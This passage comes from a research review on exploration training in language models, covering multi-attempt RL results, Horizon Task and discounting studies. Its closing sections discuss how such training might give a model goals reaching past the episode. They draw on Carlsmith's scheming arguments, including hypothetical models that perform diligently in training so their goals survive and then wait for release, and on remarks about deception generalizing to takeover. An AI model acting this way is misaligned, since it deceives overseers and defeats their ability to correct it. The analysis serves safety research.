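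The maze results of Lin and colleagues give another view of exploration. They counted how many new positions a model visited after it had failed:

| New positions visited | Untrained model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt, after one failure | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| Third attempt, after two failures | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

ORBIT explored most, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for about four fifths of the increase on the second attempt. Visiting new positions after a failure also doesn't require giving up present reward, because if the old route didn't reach the goal, a new one is the best choice for the current attempt too. In one transcript, the ORBIT model decides to go right from a certain square because it went up from there last time and failed. The same choice would make sense for maximizing reward on the current attempt alone.

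Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, improved exploration without scoring a series of attempts. In their method, PAPRIKA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated at least 20 attempts at each of several thousand tasks in ten groups, including twenty questions, Battleship and a customer-service exercise. They first trained the model to imitate successful attempts, then to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over a randomly chosen worse one. This raised the success rate by an average of 47% of its original level across the ten groups, and the model needed fewer turns.

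Some of this skill transferred. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on every group except the bandit problem, its success at identifying the best arm rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. When they held out Mastermind instead, the model barely improved at it. The bandit test scores only the model's final choice, after a fixed budget of 20 pulls, so the only drawback of trying a poor arm is that it uses up a pull. In twenty questions, a good question helps the model a few turns later in the same game. PAPRIKA therefore taught a model to seek useful information, including in a game it hadn't trained on, using a score that counted only results within a single episode.

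### Is the first-attempt dip a sacrifice?

LaMer's first attempts scored lower than GiGPO's on two of the three tasks, by 7.9 points on MineSweeper and 5.6 on Webshop, and 0.8 points higher on Sokoban. The LaMer model may be giving up some early success to learn about the task. Jiang and colleagues lean toward this interpretation, describing a model that has learned to explore in the earlier episodes and adapt in the later ones.

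The differences between the tasks fit that reading. Sokoban, the one task without a dip, shows the whole board, so there is no hidden information to uncover. MineSweeper hides the mines, and Webshop hides product details until the model opens a page. The exchange was also worthwhile by the training objective. If a success on the first attempt counts 1, one on the second 0.6 and one on the third 0.36, the LaMer model scores 0.60 on MineSweeper and the GiGPO model 0.54. On Webshop they score 0.79 and 0.74.

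But the same arithmetic shows that the dip may not have helped. Suppose the LaMer model had matched GiGPO's 52.0% on the first attempt at MineSweeper and kept its own rate of recovery afterwards. Its results would have been worth about 0.66, though this estimate is somewhat generous because a stronger first attempt would leave harder boards for the second. The dip was worthwhile only if the weaker first attempts caused some of the later recoveries. One could test this by having the GiGPO model play the first attempt and the LaMer model take over, as Mittal and colleagues did with number guessing. If recoveries became rarer, LaMer's own first attempts must have been helping the later ones.

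Less practice at first attempts and a noisier training signal could easily explain the dip, without the model giving up reward on purpose. All of GiGPO's 24 attempts per update were first attempts, but at most eight of LaMer's were. The rest trained the LaMer model to act after a failure. Its signal was noisier because the return for a first-attempt action includes the results of later attempts, which vary for reasons unrelated to that action.

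Varied play could also produce a dip. Jiang and colleagues measured how many different routes each model took through the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this variety considerably, and LaMer preserved more of it. A model that hasn't settled on one way to play will sometimes miss the best opening, but it is less likely to repeat a failure. Variety can't fully explain LaMer's results, since the untrained model was the most varied and solved only 8.6% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts.

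The dip also disappears with a different base model. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer's first attempts at MineSweeper succeeded 47.7% of the time, against 39.1% for GiGPO. On Sokoban the figures were 17.6% and 5.9%. The task and scoring rule were the same, so the objective alone does not explain the dip in Qwen3-4B. The Llama model could still be sacrificing first-attempt success, with a weak baseline hiding the loss. Comparing first-attempt success rates can't rule out such a sacrifice, nor could it establish one in Qwen3-4B.

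The results in *LatentGym* are similarly mixed. Mittal and colleagues report each model's reward on the last game and the percentage change since the first, so the first-game reward can be estimated. The sequence-trained model started lower than the single-game model on Wordle (about 0.55 against 0.62) and on a game about when to accept a candidate (0.63 against 0.70). On the other four kinds of game, it started level or higher. If training over a sequence regularly produced early sacrifice, it would probably appear in more than two of the six kinds of game.

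### Larger models and cheaper failures

Lin and colleagues found a possible case of a larger model sacrificing early reward. When they trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, success on the third attempt rose most with size. First-attempt success improved only modestly and could drop for the largest model. They cautiously suggest that larger models may devote more of the early interaction to gathering information.

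Their method of comparison makes this hard to assess. For each model size, they chose the version from training that did best on the third attempt. This favours versions with strong final attempts but not strong first ones, so the selection could explain a drop in first-attempt performance. They also ran ordinary reinforcement learning only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the largest model's first attempts have no baseline.

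A poor start is less surprising with MAGE, because early failure lowers its score only a little. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse than the baselines in the first two episodes. On Sokoban, success rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3%. They call this a "slow-start, high-finish" pattern and take it as confirmation that the model probes strategically. But a Sokoban board is fully visible, so although a failed attempt may show the model that a plan gets a box stuck, the model could have worked that out by looking at the board. The measure also counts a puzzle as solved once any attempt succeeds, so some rise is inevitable.

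If a poor first score is barely penalized, training also puts less pressure on the model to play the first attempt well, so that attempt may be sloppy without being informative. Yang and colleagues tested replacing the reward for improvement with the absolute score of each attempt, much as LaMer does. Final success on ALFWorld was nearly the same, at 89.8% against 91.4%, but on Webshop the model hardly improved from one attempt to the next. This supports rewarding improvement but doesn't show whether the early failures were useful.

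The models' written reasoning is also a poor guide. In one MineSweeper reflection that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the trained model recommends a cell because it isn't next to any revealed cell, yet also cites the number on a revealed cell right beside the recommended one. Such a reflection may still help the next attempt, but it isn't evidence that the model weighed the downside of a move against what the move would reveal.

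The moves themselves would be better evidence. In the version of Mastermind that Lin and colleagues used, the model has three guesses at a three-digit code, and the feedback after each guess rules out some of the 120 possibilities. A model optimized only for the present game would use its third guess on a code that could still be right. If the feedback on a code already ruled out would narrow the possibilities further for the next game, a model optimized for the whole series might guess that code instead, which would clearly sacrifice any chance of winning the present game. A comparable test in MineSweeper is whether the model opens a riskier but more informative cell when a safer one is available.

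### Changing the number of attempts

Even proof that the model sacrifices reward on the first attempt wouldn't show whether it had calculated that this was worthwhile or had merely learned to start that way. LaMer's prompt for the first attempt doesn't mention later ones, so the model gets the same input as it would if it had only one attempt. A user who gave it a single attempt at MineSweeper should therefore expect the same 44.1%. If the dip is a sacrifice, the model makes it whether or not there is a later attempt to benefit. That looks like a habit, but the test isn't a fair one, because the prompt gives the model no way to tell the two cases apart. ORBIT's prompt does announce several episodes and a fixed total budget of steps, though it doesn't give the number of episodes.

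Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their models on three attempts, as did Lin and colleagues. Mittal and colleagues used ten games for both. Only Yang and colleagues tested on more attempts than they trained on. After training on three, they reported that success on Webshop reached 100% by the fifth attempt, and they gave a figure for ALFWorld within ten. Those results show that the model could still succeed, or at least had not lost its earlier successes, in trials longer than those it trained on. Because the measure counts a success in any attempt so far, it can't show whether the model kept exploring in the fourth attempt, or what it would have given up to do so.

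A more direct experiment would give the same model the same MineSweeper boards and tell it that it had one, three or ten attempts. If the model made fewer of the riskier, more informative moves and succeeded more often on its first attempt when it was told it had only one, it would be adjusting its exploration to the number of attempts left. Training on a fixed number of attempts doesn't reward this adjustment, so the experiment should include a model trained on trials with different numbers of attempts, with the number stated in the prompt.

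## Whether exploration shows that a model values the future

A model can explore without valuing future reward. It might try an unpromising option because its estimates are noisy or because it has learned to try unfamiliar things, and in either case it can look as if it is giving up present reward for later reward. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by removing later reward from training and by changing how many choices remain. They have also asked models to choose between sooner and later rewards.

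### Removing later reward from training

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to predict the value of each available action. The model's objective was to maximize reward, with no bonus for exploring. It faced each task repeatedly, with a fixed chance after each episode that a new task would replace the current one. In the main runs this chance was 1 in 30, so a task lasted 30 episodes on average.

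One kind of task was a bandit with three arms, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find. Reaching the goal in *t* steps gave a reward of 1/*t*, so finding a shorter route in one episode could raise the reward in the next. Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and an agent with prior knowledge of the task scored 1.

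They then set the cross-episode discount factor, normally 0.9, to zero, so that the agent got no credit for reward in later episodes. Exploration persisted in the bandit, contrary to their expectation, with no appreciable loss of reward. In Frozen Lake, the agent scored 0.408 with a factor of zero and 0.670 with a nonzero one. Credit for later reward helped there, but even without it the agent did far better than random play. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because they also report that the better agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random and perfect play, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.670.

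The bandit result is more surprising because later reward could not influence training. The method is a form of Q-learning, which usually adds an estimate of future value to each reward. In the bandit, each pull is in effect an episode, so a discount factor of zero removes that estimate and the network learns only to predict the next payoff.

Rentschler and Roberts also tested whether exploration depends on repeated tasks and on memory. First they changed how long each task lasted:

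| Average episodes per task | Bandit score | Frozen Lake score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Then they changed how much of its history the model could read, measured in tokens (the small units in which a language model takes in its input):

| Tokens of history | Bandit score | Frozen Lake score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
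| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |

With 32 tokens, the bandit score also fell to about zero. Frozen Lake needs more memory because each episode takes up more of it.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration requires both repetition and memory. But their scores measure reward, and exploring doesn't raise reward if the agent can't use what it finds. When each task lasts a single episode, an agent would score poorly however much it explored. The score of Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design, fell from 0.614 to −0.066 as the average task length went from 30 episodes to one. The tables therefore show that exploration stopped being useful, but not whether the agent stopped exploring.

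### How a short-sighted agent could still explore

An agent that cares only about the next payoff will still sometimes try new arms. Suppose each arm's chance of paying off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the estimated chance for an untried arm is one half. If the first arm fails on the first try, its estimated chance drops to one third, and the agent switches to another arm. If it pays, the estimate rises to two thirds and the agent stays with it, even though another arm might be much better.

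Rentschler and Roberts propose a mechanism that would make the agent explore more than this. It resembles Thompson sampling, which repeats four steps:

1. Work out from past results how likely each possible value of each arm is.
2. Draw one value at random for each arm, with likelier values coming up more often.
3. Play the arm with the highest draw.
4. Update the estimates with the result.

When one arm has paid once and the other two are untried, Thompson sampling has only a 50% chance of playing the arm that paid. The untried arms could be very good or very bad, so one of them often gets the highest draw. As results accumulate, the draws vary less and the choices become more consistent.

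A network trained to predict reward would normally output an average, and always choosing the action with the highest average is a greedy strategy. The hypothesis is that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, also responds to incidental details in the long record of past actions and rewards. Two records that support the same average could then produce different predictions, as two random draws would. If these differences are large when the agent has little evidence and shrink as it learns more, choosing the action with the highest prediction would work like Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling*.

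As evidence for the hypothesis, Rentschler and Roberts ran the zero-discount agent many times on a bandit with the same payoff probabilities, starting each run with a different random history. The agent's choices varied widely between runs at first and became more consistent with experience. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a purely greedy agent would also show it, because different early results would make different arms look best. A better test would fix the number of successes and failures for each arm and shuffle only their order. If the choices still varied, and the agent chose each arm about as often as that arm was likely to be the best, that would support the hypothesis much more strongly. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of the mechanism and that it may not carry over to more complex tasks.

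Real Thompson sampling ignores how many attempts remain. On the last pull in the example above, it would still have a 50% chance of leaving the arm that paid. Each time it left, it would give up one sixth of a point in expected reward for information it could never use. An agent can therefore sacrifice expected reward and gain useful information without valuing the future at all. The experiment had no known final attempt on which to detect this, because a task had the same probability of ending after each episode.

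The training data also limits how far the result applies to exploration training. It came from randomly chosen actions, so the agent's own choices did not affect the data, and every arm appeared often. In LaMer and similar methods, the model's own play produces the data, so an option the model stops trying disappears from training. Even so, the zero-discount result shows that memory and a good prediction of immediate reward can be enough to produce exploration in a simple bandit. That is reason for caution about MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an oversight method that removes credit for later reward.

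### Changing how many choices remain

In 2014, the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, which varies the value of information while keeping everything else the same. A player faces two slot machines whose payouts vary around fixed but unknown averages. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows which. Researchers compare only the first free choice, when players in both conditions have seen the same amount of evidence.

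Suppose the left machine has paid 52 on its only play and the right machine has paid 55, 58 and 55. A player with one choice left would probably earn more from the right machine. If six choices are left, trying the left machine again could increase the total payout, because the player can keep using it if it turns out to be better.

Choosing the machine with fewer plays is *directed exploration*, since that machine offers more information. In other games the player must first try each machine twice, so both offer equal information. In these games, choosing the machine with the lower average so far counts as *random exploration*.

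The relevant evidence is the change in the number of exploratory choices as the horizon, the number of choices left, gets longer. Liking unfamiliar machines or being careless would not make a player explore more when six choices remain than when fewer do.

People explore more when they have more choices left. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 1,392 participants. Participants favoured the less familiar machine more strongly when they had six choices to come than when they had one, and their choices were also noisier. Neural networks trained to predict the first free choice were right 81.1% of the time in the one-choice games and 73.1% in the six-choice games. A gap remained when the networks were given the participant's identity, and it was present in participants' very first games. In the six-choice games, choices became more predictable as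 the end approached.

Random choices can still reflect foresight. People seem to vary their choices more when they have more time to benefit from a lucky discovery. Thompson sampling also becomes less random over time, but because the agent has learned more. The Horizon Task separates these two causes by comparing players who have the same evidence but different numbers of choices left.

### Language models in the Horizon Task

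The best-known results come from models several generations old. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 a written version of the task. The model earned more than people did overall, with an average regret of 2.72 points against their 3.24. But when six choices remained, it was not significantly more likely to pick the less familiar machine on its first free choice, and its choices were not significantly noisier.

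GPT-3 also tended to choose the machine it had seen more often, even when it had no reason to. Binz and Schulz suggest that this happened partly because it was trained to predict text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. This bias can hide a weak preference for information, which is one reason to compare the two horizons instead of counting exploratory choices.

The wording of the prompt affected performance considerably. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, tested three OpenAI models with different prompts and amounts of randomness in their answers. With some simple changes to the prompt, regret fell over the six choices, as it does for people. This weakens any general claim about what GPT-3 could do, since Binz and Schulz used a single prompt. Loya and colleagues interpret the fall in regret as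 a human-like balance between exploring and exploiting. But regret can also fall because each play adds evidence, even if the model never chooses a machine to learn about it. The results therefore don't show that the models explored more because six choices remained.

When Loya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to choose the less familiar machine, it did worse than random play. When they told it to choose the machine with the higher average and gave it the necessary calculations, it did better than people. The task rewards exploration only in moderation, so a model can score well without exploring much.

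Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, found the same mismatch across more models. All but one of the seven well-known models they describe in detail earned more than people did in the Horizon Task, but the models generally lacked human-like exploration. The exception was the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which chose more randomly than people did.

Imitating people didn't reliably produce the horizon effect either. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that it predicted people's next choices about as well as a model designed for such tasks. But when Centaur played whole games by itself, it didn't reproduce the effect of having six choices rather than one. Predicting a person's next choice is easier because their earlier choices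 already reflect a strategy, which a model playing alone has to supply itself.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Horizon Task with recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The closest study, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a two-armed bandit with ten rounds and varied how much the models could think. More thinking led to more directed exploration. With high thinking effort, o3-mini favoured uncertain arms more than people did, and Gemini came closer to the human level.

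The results differed on a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. As in the other task, thinking made the models respond more favourably to uncertainty, but they still did much less directed exploration than people. Exploration should matter most here, because an arm that was poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds within either task, so their results can't show whether a model explores less when it has less time to use what it learns.

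Knowing the horizon may not be enough to make a model explore. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 100 attempts to find a good action. The model's exploration rate was 0.23 when the prompt stated the number of attempts, and 0.28 when the prompt also explained that only its best action would count. Under that rule, the only downside of a bad attempt is that it leaves one fewer to try something else. *EconEvals* concludes that not knowing the horizon can't fully explain the model's low exploration. Newer models may do better, but a test of them would still need to separate a failure to value information from a failure to plan how to get it.

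### Asking models to choose between sooner and later rewards

A model's time preference can be measured more directly by asking whether it would take 19 cents soon or wait for 20. A person who likes both options equally values the later payment at 95% of its face value, so their discount factor for that delay is 0.95.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Each model named the first one where it would wait for the larger payment. The researchers inferred a discount factor from the answer, then repeated the test after telling the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented.

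The largest shift the scale allowed was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the models with the clearest reasoning abilities, came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more after being told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answers in all trials, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

When told to act as an AI agent, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose the later rewards. Mazyaki and colleagues take this to mean that the models regard themselves as future-oriented, but the models may have answered as they expected an AI agent to answer. The prompt assigned them a role and the payments were hypothetical, so the test measures how a model portrays patience at least as much as whether it gives anything up.

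A more detailed study looked inside a model. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of the small model that Jiang and colleagues used for LaMer. They estimated discount rates with a standard questionnaire for people. Psychologists often describe human answers with the formula

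$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kD},$$

where *r* is a reward, *D* is the delay in days, *V* is what the delayed reward is worth now, and *k* measures impatience. For people, *k* was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. For the language models it was below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least $87. Taken at face value, the models were several times more patient than people.

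But their patience was unstable. Asking an 8-billion-parameter model to reason step by step made it more patient, while the same change made the 4-billion-parameter model favour the present more. The 4-billion-parameter model also had trouble with deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline for the outcome to count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time.

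Choosing money that arrives after the deadline did not show a concern for the distant future, because the choice depended largely on the order in which the options appeared and almost not at all on the size of the later reward. Of the 29 other models in the comparison, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the option that could pay by the deadline at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A stated deadline is therefore a poor way to tell a small model that it is on its last attempt, unless an experimenter first checks that the model can use the deadline.

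Rios-Sialer and colleagues used *activation patching* to find where the preference arises. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the internal activity at one point from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and other methods pointed to a set of components in layers 17 to 35, with the attention part of layer 24, which moves information between positions in the text, having an especially large effect.

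They could also shift the preference by adding a fixed pattern of activity, known as a *steering vector*, while the model ran. At layer 22, this made the long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. In free text, steering moved the model's focus from immediate problems towards long-term strategy, and reversing the vector had the opposite effect. Stronger steering eventually made the text worse.

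The study therefore offers a way to change a model's time preference without changing its instructions. But the same layers carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, so they are not dedicated to time preference. The steering results cover written choices and text, so they don't show whether the model would accept a lower score in a game to learn something useful.

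### Do stated preferences predict exploration?

Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of test. Claude and text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, strongly favoured larger, later rewards when choosing between payments, but explored less than people in the Horizon Task. The chat version of Llama 2 70B was also patient in the payment test but made unusually random choices in the bandit. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these cases show that a model can express patience without exploring much.

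A model's stated intention during a task should be a better guide than its opinion about money, because it concerns the choice the model is about to make. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared stated intentions with actions in problems where a model repeatedly chooses what to test next. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A second language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploration, and the researchers compared that rating with how unusual the chosen action was, how much it differed from earlier ones, and how much it added to the range already covered.

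The ratings had no correlation with the first two measures and only a weak one with the third. The study also found that the models reliably acted on their intentions to explore, but the actions they considered exploratory weren't very informative. When the researchers gave the reasoning models a tool that estimated uncertainty, the stated intention correlated with all three measures. Some of the gap between stated intention and actual exploration therefore comes from a lack of skill at identifying what is worth testing, which is little evidence of how much a model values the future.

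Steering could provide a more direct test. An experimenter could steer a small Qwen model towards preferring later rewards and then have it play MineSweeper over three attempts. If steering made the model open riskier, more informative cells on its first attempt but not on its last, its written preference and its exploration would probably share a cause. If steering changed only how the model talks about the future, the payment questions would be measuring something other than what drives its exploration.

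### Comparing a model before and after exploration training

The closest result comes from *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, in which Binz and Schulz trained recurrent networks on the Horizon Task to maximize total reward over a game. On the first free choice, the networks explored more when six choices remained than when only one did. Both directed and random exploration increased, though random exploration increased less.

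They also limited the number of bits needed to describe each network's weights. Networks allowed more bits adjusted their directed exploration more strongly to the horizon, while the adjustment in random exploration stayed about the same. A network seems to need more bits to take the remaining choices into account when seeking information than to vary its choices.

So exploration training can teach a network to respond to the number of choices left. But the games used in both training and testing gave these networks either one choice or six. The networks could have learned a separate strategy for each number instead of a general way to calculate the value of information. Testing them on games with three or twelve choices would help distinguish these possibilities. The networks were also not language models, and the study didn't compare the same network before and after training.

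For that comparison, researchers would start with a language model that can follow simple instructions. They would train one copy on separate attempts and another on whole trials of varying length. Both copies would get the same tasks and amount of practice, and the prompt would state how many attempts remained. The researchers would then test both copies and the original model on trial lengths that neither copy had seen in training.

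The two-option problem, where A always returns 0.5 and B has a 40% chance of being the good kind, gives exact predictions for such a test. As in the Horizon Task, the experimenter could dictate the early choices, having the model take A until either two attempts or one remained. The model would then know equally little about B in both cases.

| What determines the choice | Two attempts left | Last attempt |
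|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward now | A | A |
| Value of information | B | A |
| Habit of trying the unknown | B | B |
| Thompson sampling | B 40% of the time | B 40% of the time |

The experimenter can tell the last two rows apart by changing B's chance of being good. A model with a habit of trying the unknown would choose B whatever that chance was, while a model using Thompson sampling would choose B 30% of the time if the chance were 30%. The experimenter should also show the model B's reward and check that it then chooses correctly, because a model that can't use the result has no reason to seek it.

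This design would also help explain LaMer's weaker first attempts on some tasks, where the model might be deliberately giving up reward or just playing worse. If training on whole trials makes the model choose B more often with two attempts left, but not on the last attempt, then it has taught the model to give up reward when the information can still be useful. If the original model already behaves this way, the training didn't teach it to. If the model's rate of choosing B rises by the same amount at both points, the training has made it explore more without making it respond to how many attempts are left.

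## Whether the valuation extends past the trained horizon

A model that tries option B with two attempts left and takes the sure option A on its last attempt may still value payoff after the trial. If nothing it learns can carry over to a later task, a model that values later payoff with no time limit would also take A on the last attempt.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model trained over several attempts would give up reward to help a later task. Arguments on both sides therefore rely mostly on which behaviors training can penalize, and partly on experiments with agents that run for longer than they did in training.

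### Concern that costs nothing in training

Training updates depend only on reward. If every training trial starts with a new task and an empty memory, a model that would help later tasks if it could has no way to do so, and it gets the same reward as a model that wouldn't. Reward in that case neither strengthens nor weakens concern for later tasks. Whether the model has that concern depends on what it was like before this training and on which goals training most easily produces.

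*non myopia stories*, an essay on how a model could come to care about more than the present episode, argues that open-ended goals are easier to find. Its example is an AI that collects stamps and is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's total. The essay counts the goal of collecting stamps indefinitely as simpler than the goal of collecting them until 11:59 pm, because only the second needs a duration. Carlsmith similarly argues that a model given five minutes for a maths problem could learn to want the problem solved, and needn't stop wanting that when the time is up.

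But a goal can be limited to one episode without mentioning time. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model's goal is to answer honestly, regardless of what the answer leads to. Exploration training can also make a time limit simpler to represent. If the prompt states how many attempts remain, the model has to track that number to explore at the right moments, so a goal that ends when the number reaches zero adds little complexity. The first-attempt prompts that Jiang and colleagues used for LaMer don't mention later attempts, so their model has no such count to reuse.

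Even a model that learns a limit may not learn the one its developers intended. The trained horizon is a stretch of calendar time, but Carlsmith points out that a model might measure its limit in simulated steps, tokens or clicks. A model that learned to finish office tasks within 100 clicks could take ten minutes or a month to use them, depending on how quickly the user replies. He thinks this mismatch makes it more likely that the model's goals will extend past the episode in some sense.

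The model may also start out with something like long-term goals. Language models learn from text by people who plan years ahead, and *non myopia stories* suggests that a model trained on short tasks might lapse into simulating such a person. If so, the model could care about the distant future after exploration training simply because the training didn't remove a concern it already had.

### Two routes to a longer goal

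Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. The goal may arise for reasons unrelated to how it makes the model treat training. Or training may push the model towards the goal because a model that has it will try to perform well to keep training from changing the goal.

He illustrates the unrelated reasons with the model that collects gold coins. It comes to want coins over all time before it knows that it is in training or that other episodes exist. This goal costs it little or no reward, because it seldom has to choose between coins now and coins later. Once it understands its situation, it sees that it will get the most coins over all time if its goal survives training, so it collects coins diligently and waits for release. In a second version, a scientist model already understands training when it starts wanting to learn as much about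 the universe as it can.

A model could also develop a longer-term goal by trying to make sense of its own habits. Carlsmith describes a model that at first learns only various impulses towards coins, which serve it well enough for much of training. When it starts to reflect on them, it decides that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term ethical goals in roughly this way. Carlsmith is sceptical of the comparison, since many people never reflect so systematically, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. If models do go through this process, though, a habit of exploring could later turn into a concern for the future that training never favoured.

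*non myopia stories* gives an example of how training could extend the time horizon of an AI's goal. The AI wants only blue stamps and passes up good offers of other colours, which lowers its total. If an update makes it care about blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour during training so that it can pursue blue ones afterwards. Its reward then goes up, and training reinforces the change. Teaching the AI to want stamps of all colours would also raise the reward, but the essay suggests that extending the time horizon of its goal might be easier.

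Carlsmith doubts that training would find this change easily. Updates move the weights in tiny steps, and each step has to raise reward. If a model cares about blue stamps for one extra day but can't outlast training within that day, the extra concern doesn't raise its reward. He compares this to looking for a tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, one that would make him devote himself to the far future. But he doesn't rule out that training could get there, because people are bad at judging which paths exist in a space with so many dimensions.

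This second route also requires that the model's present goal is losing it reward. Exploration training that works well puts little pressure on the model to change its goal, because a model that already takes the detour when it should, and uses what it finds, would gain little reward within the trial by caring about the next trial.

### Longer episodes

Exploration training assigns credit across several short episodes as if they were one longer episode, so Carlsmith's discussion of episode length applies to it. He imagines a model whose updates respond to the consequences of each action for a full month. The trained horizon still ends after that month, so no update can respond to the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and training would penalize a model that gave up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies. This argument is just as strong for a month-long episode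 as for a five-minute one.

Carlsmith still expects long episodes to make a goal that extends beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns more about them. A long-term goal may need many such habits and beliefs to be effective, and this model would already have some of them. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He can't justify this by simplicity, since "five minutes" isn't clearly simpler than "a month."

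Developers could also keep the episodes short and reward behaviour that looks good for the long term. In Carlsmith's example, they score a model on whether its actions seem likely to increase the company's profit next year. Since they can't see next year's results when they score it, they may not be able to tell a model that wants profit from one that wants something similar but harmful. Overall, Carlsmith thinks both methods make the goals behind scheming more likely.

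His reasons apply only weakly to a trial of three attempts. LaMer does practise preparing for the future when it writes reflections for its next attempt. But that attempt is another game on the same board, so the model learns little about how events unfold over weeks.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, has a similar view of training but doesn't expect a model's goals to extend past the trained horizon by default. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that developers would run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most. If such training taught a model to deceive, he would expect the model to seek a high score at the end of that period. Taking over the world would require goals with a much longer horizon. He considers it plausible that the deception would generalize to such goals, because no argument rules it out, but he doesn't predict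 it. Shah and Carlsmith could both be right, since Carlsmith claims only that longer training makes such goals more likely.

The essay *non myopia stories* lists "meta-learning" as a route to longer goals, which could cause confusion here. In its example, 100 stamp collectors train side by side, and every 50 days the weights of the best 50 replace those of the worst 50. This selects for collectors that plan across days, which lengthens the trained horizon, so a collector that plans 40 days ahead is still within it. One reader objected that such selection might only preserve whatever behaviour had produced stamps in the past, without creating an agent that forecasts stamps and maximizes them. The same doubt applies to any agent that explores well, since it too might only be repeating behaviour that was rewarded in training.

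### What a known ending can teach

Training discourages concern for later payoff whenever acting on it lowers reward. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes writing an impassioned letter that urges the world to solve the problem in the next century. The letter may well make a solution more likely in the long run, but the model loses the reward it could have earned by working on the problem.

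A habit of exploring also lowers reward when the model knows it is on its final attempt. In the two-option problem, A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 0.4 on average, so a model that tries B out of habit loses 0.1 on average each time it reaches a final attempt without having tried B. Suppose half the training trials allow one attempt and half allow two, and the prompt states which. A model that calculates the value of information averages 0.80 per trial. A model that always tries B first averages 0.75, as does a model that never tries it. Training therefore favours the model that explores only when it has another attempt in which to use the result.

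This pressure gets weaker as the habit gets stronger. Under a basic policy gradient, the expected push on the log-odds of trying B on a final attempt is

$$\pi(1-\pi) \times (-0.1),$$

where π is the model's present probability of trying B. At 50% the push is −0.025, and at 99% it is about −0.001, because a model that nearly always tries B hardly ever produces the better result for comparison. If developers added single-attempt trials late in training, a firmly established habit could survive for a long time.

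Single-attempt trials are much less effective against an open-ended concern for the future. If the model knows that its findings will disappear when the trial ends, it takes A and loses no reward. Training can penalize the concern only if the model believes it can affect the future and loses reward by trying to.

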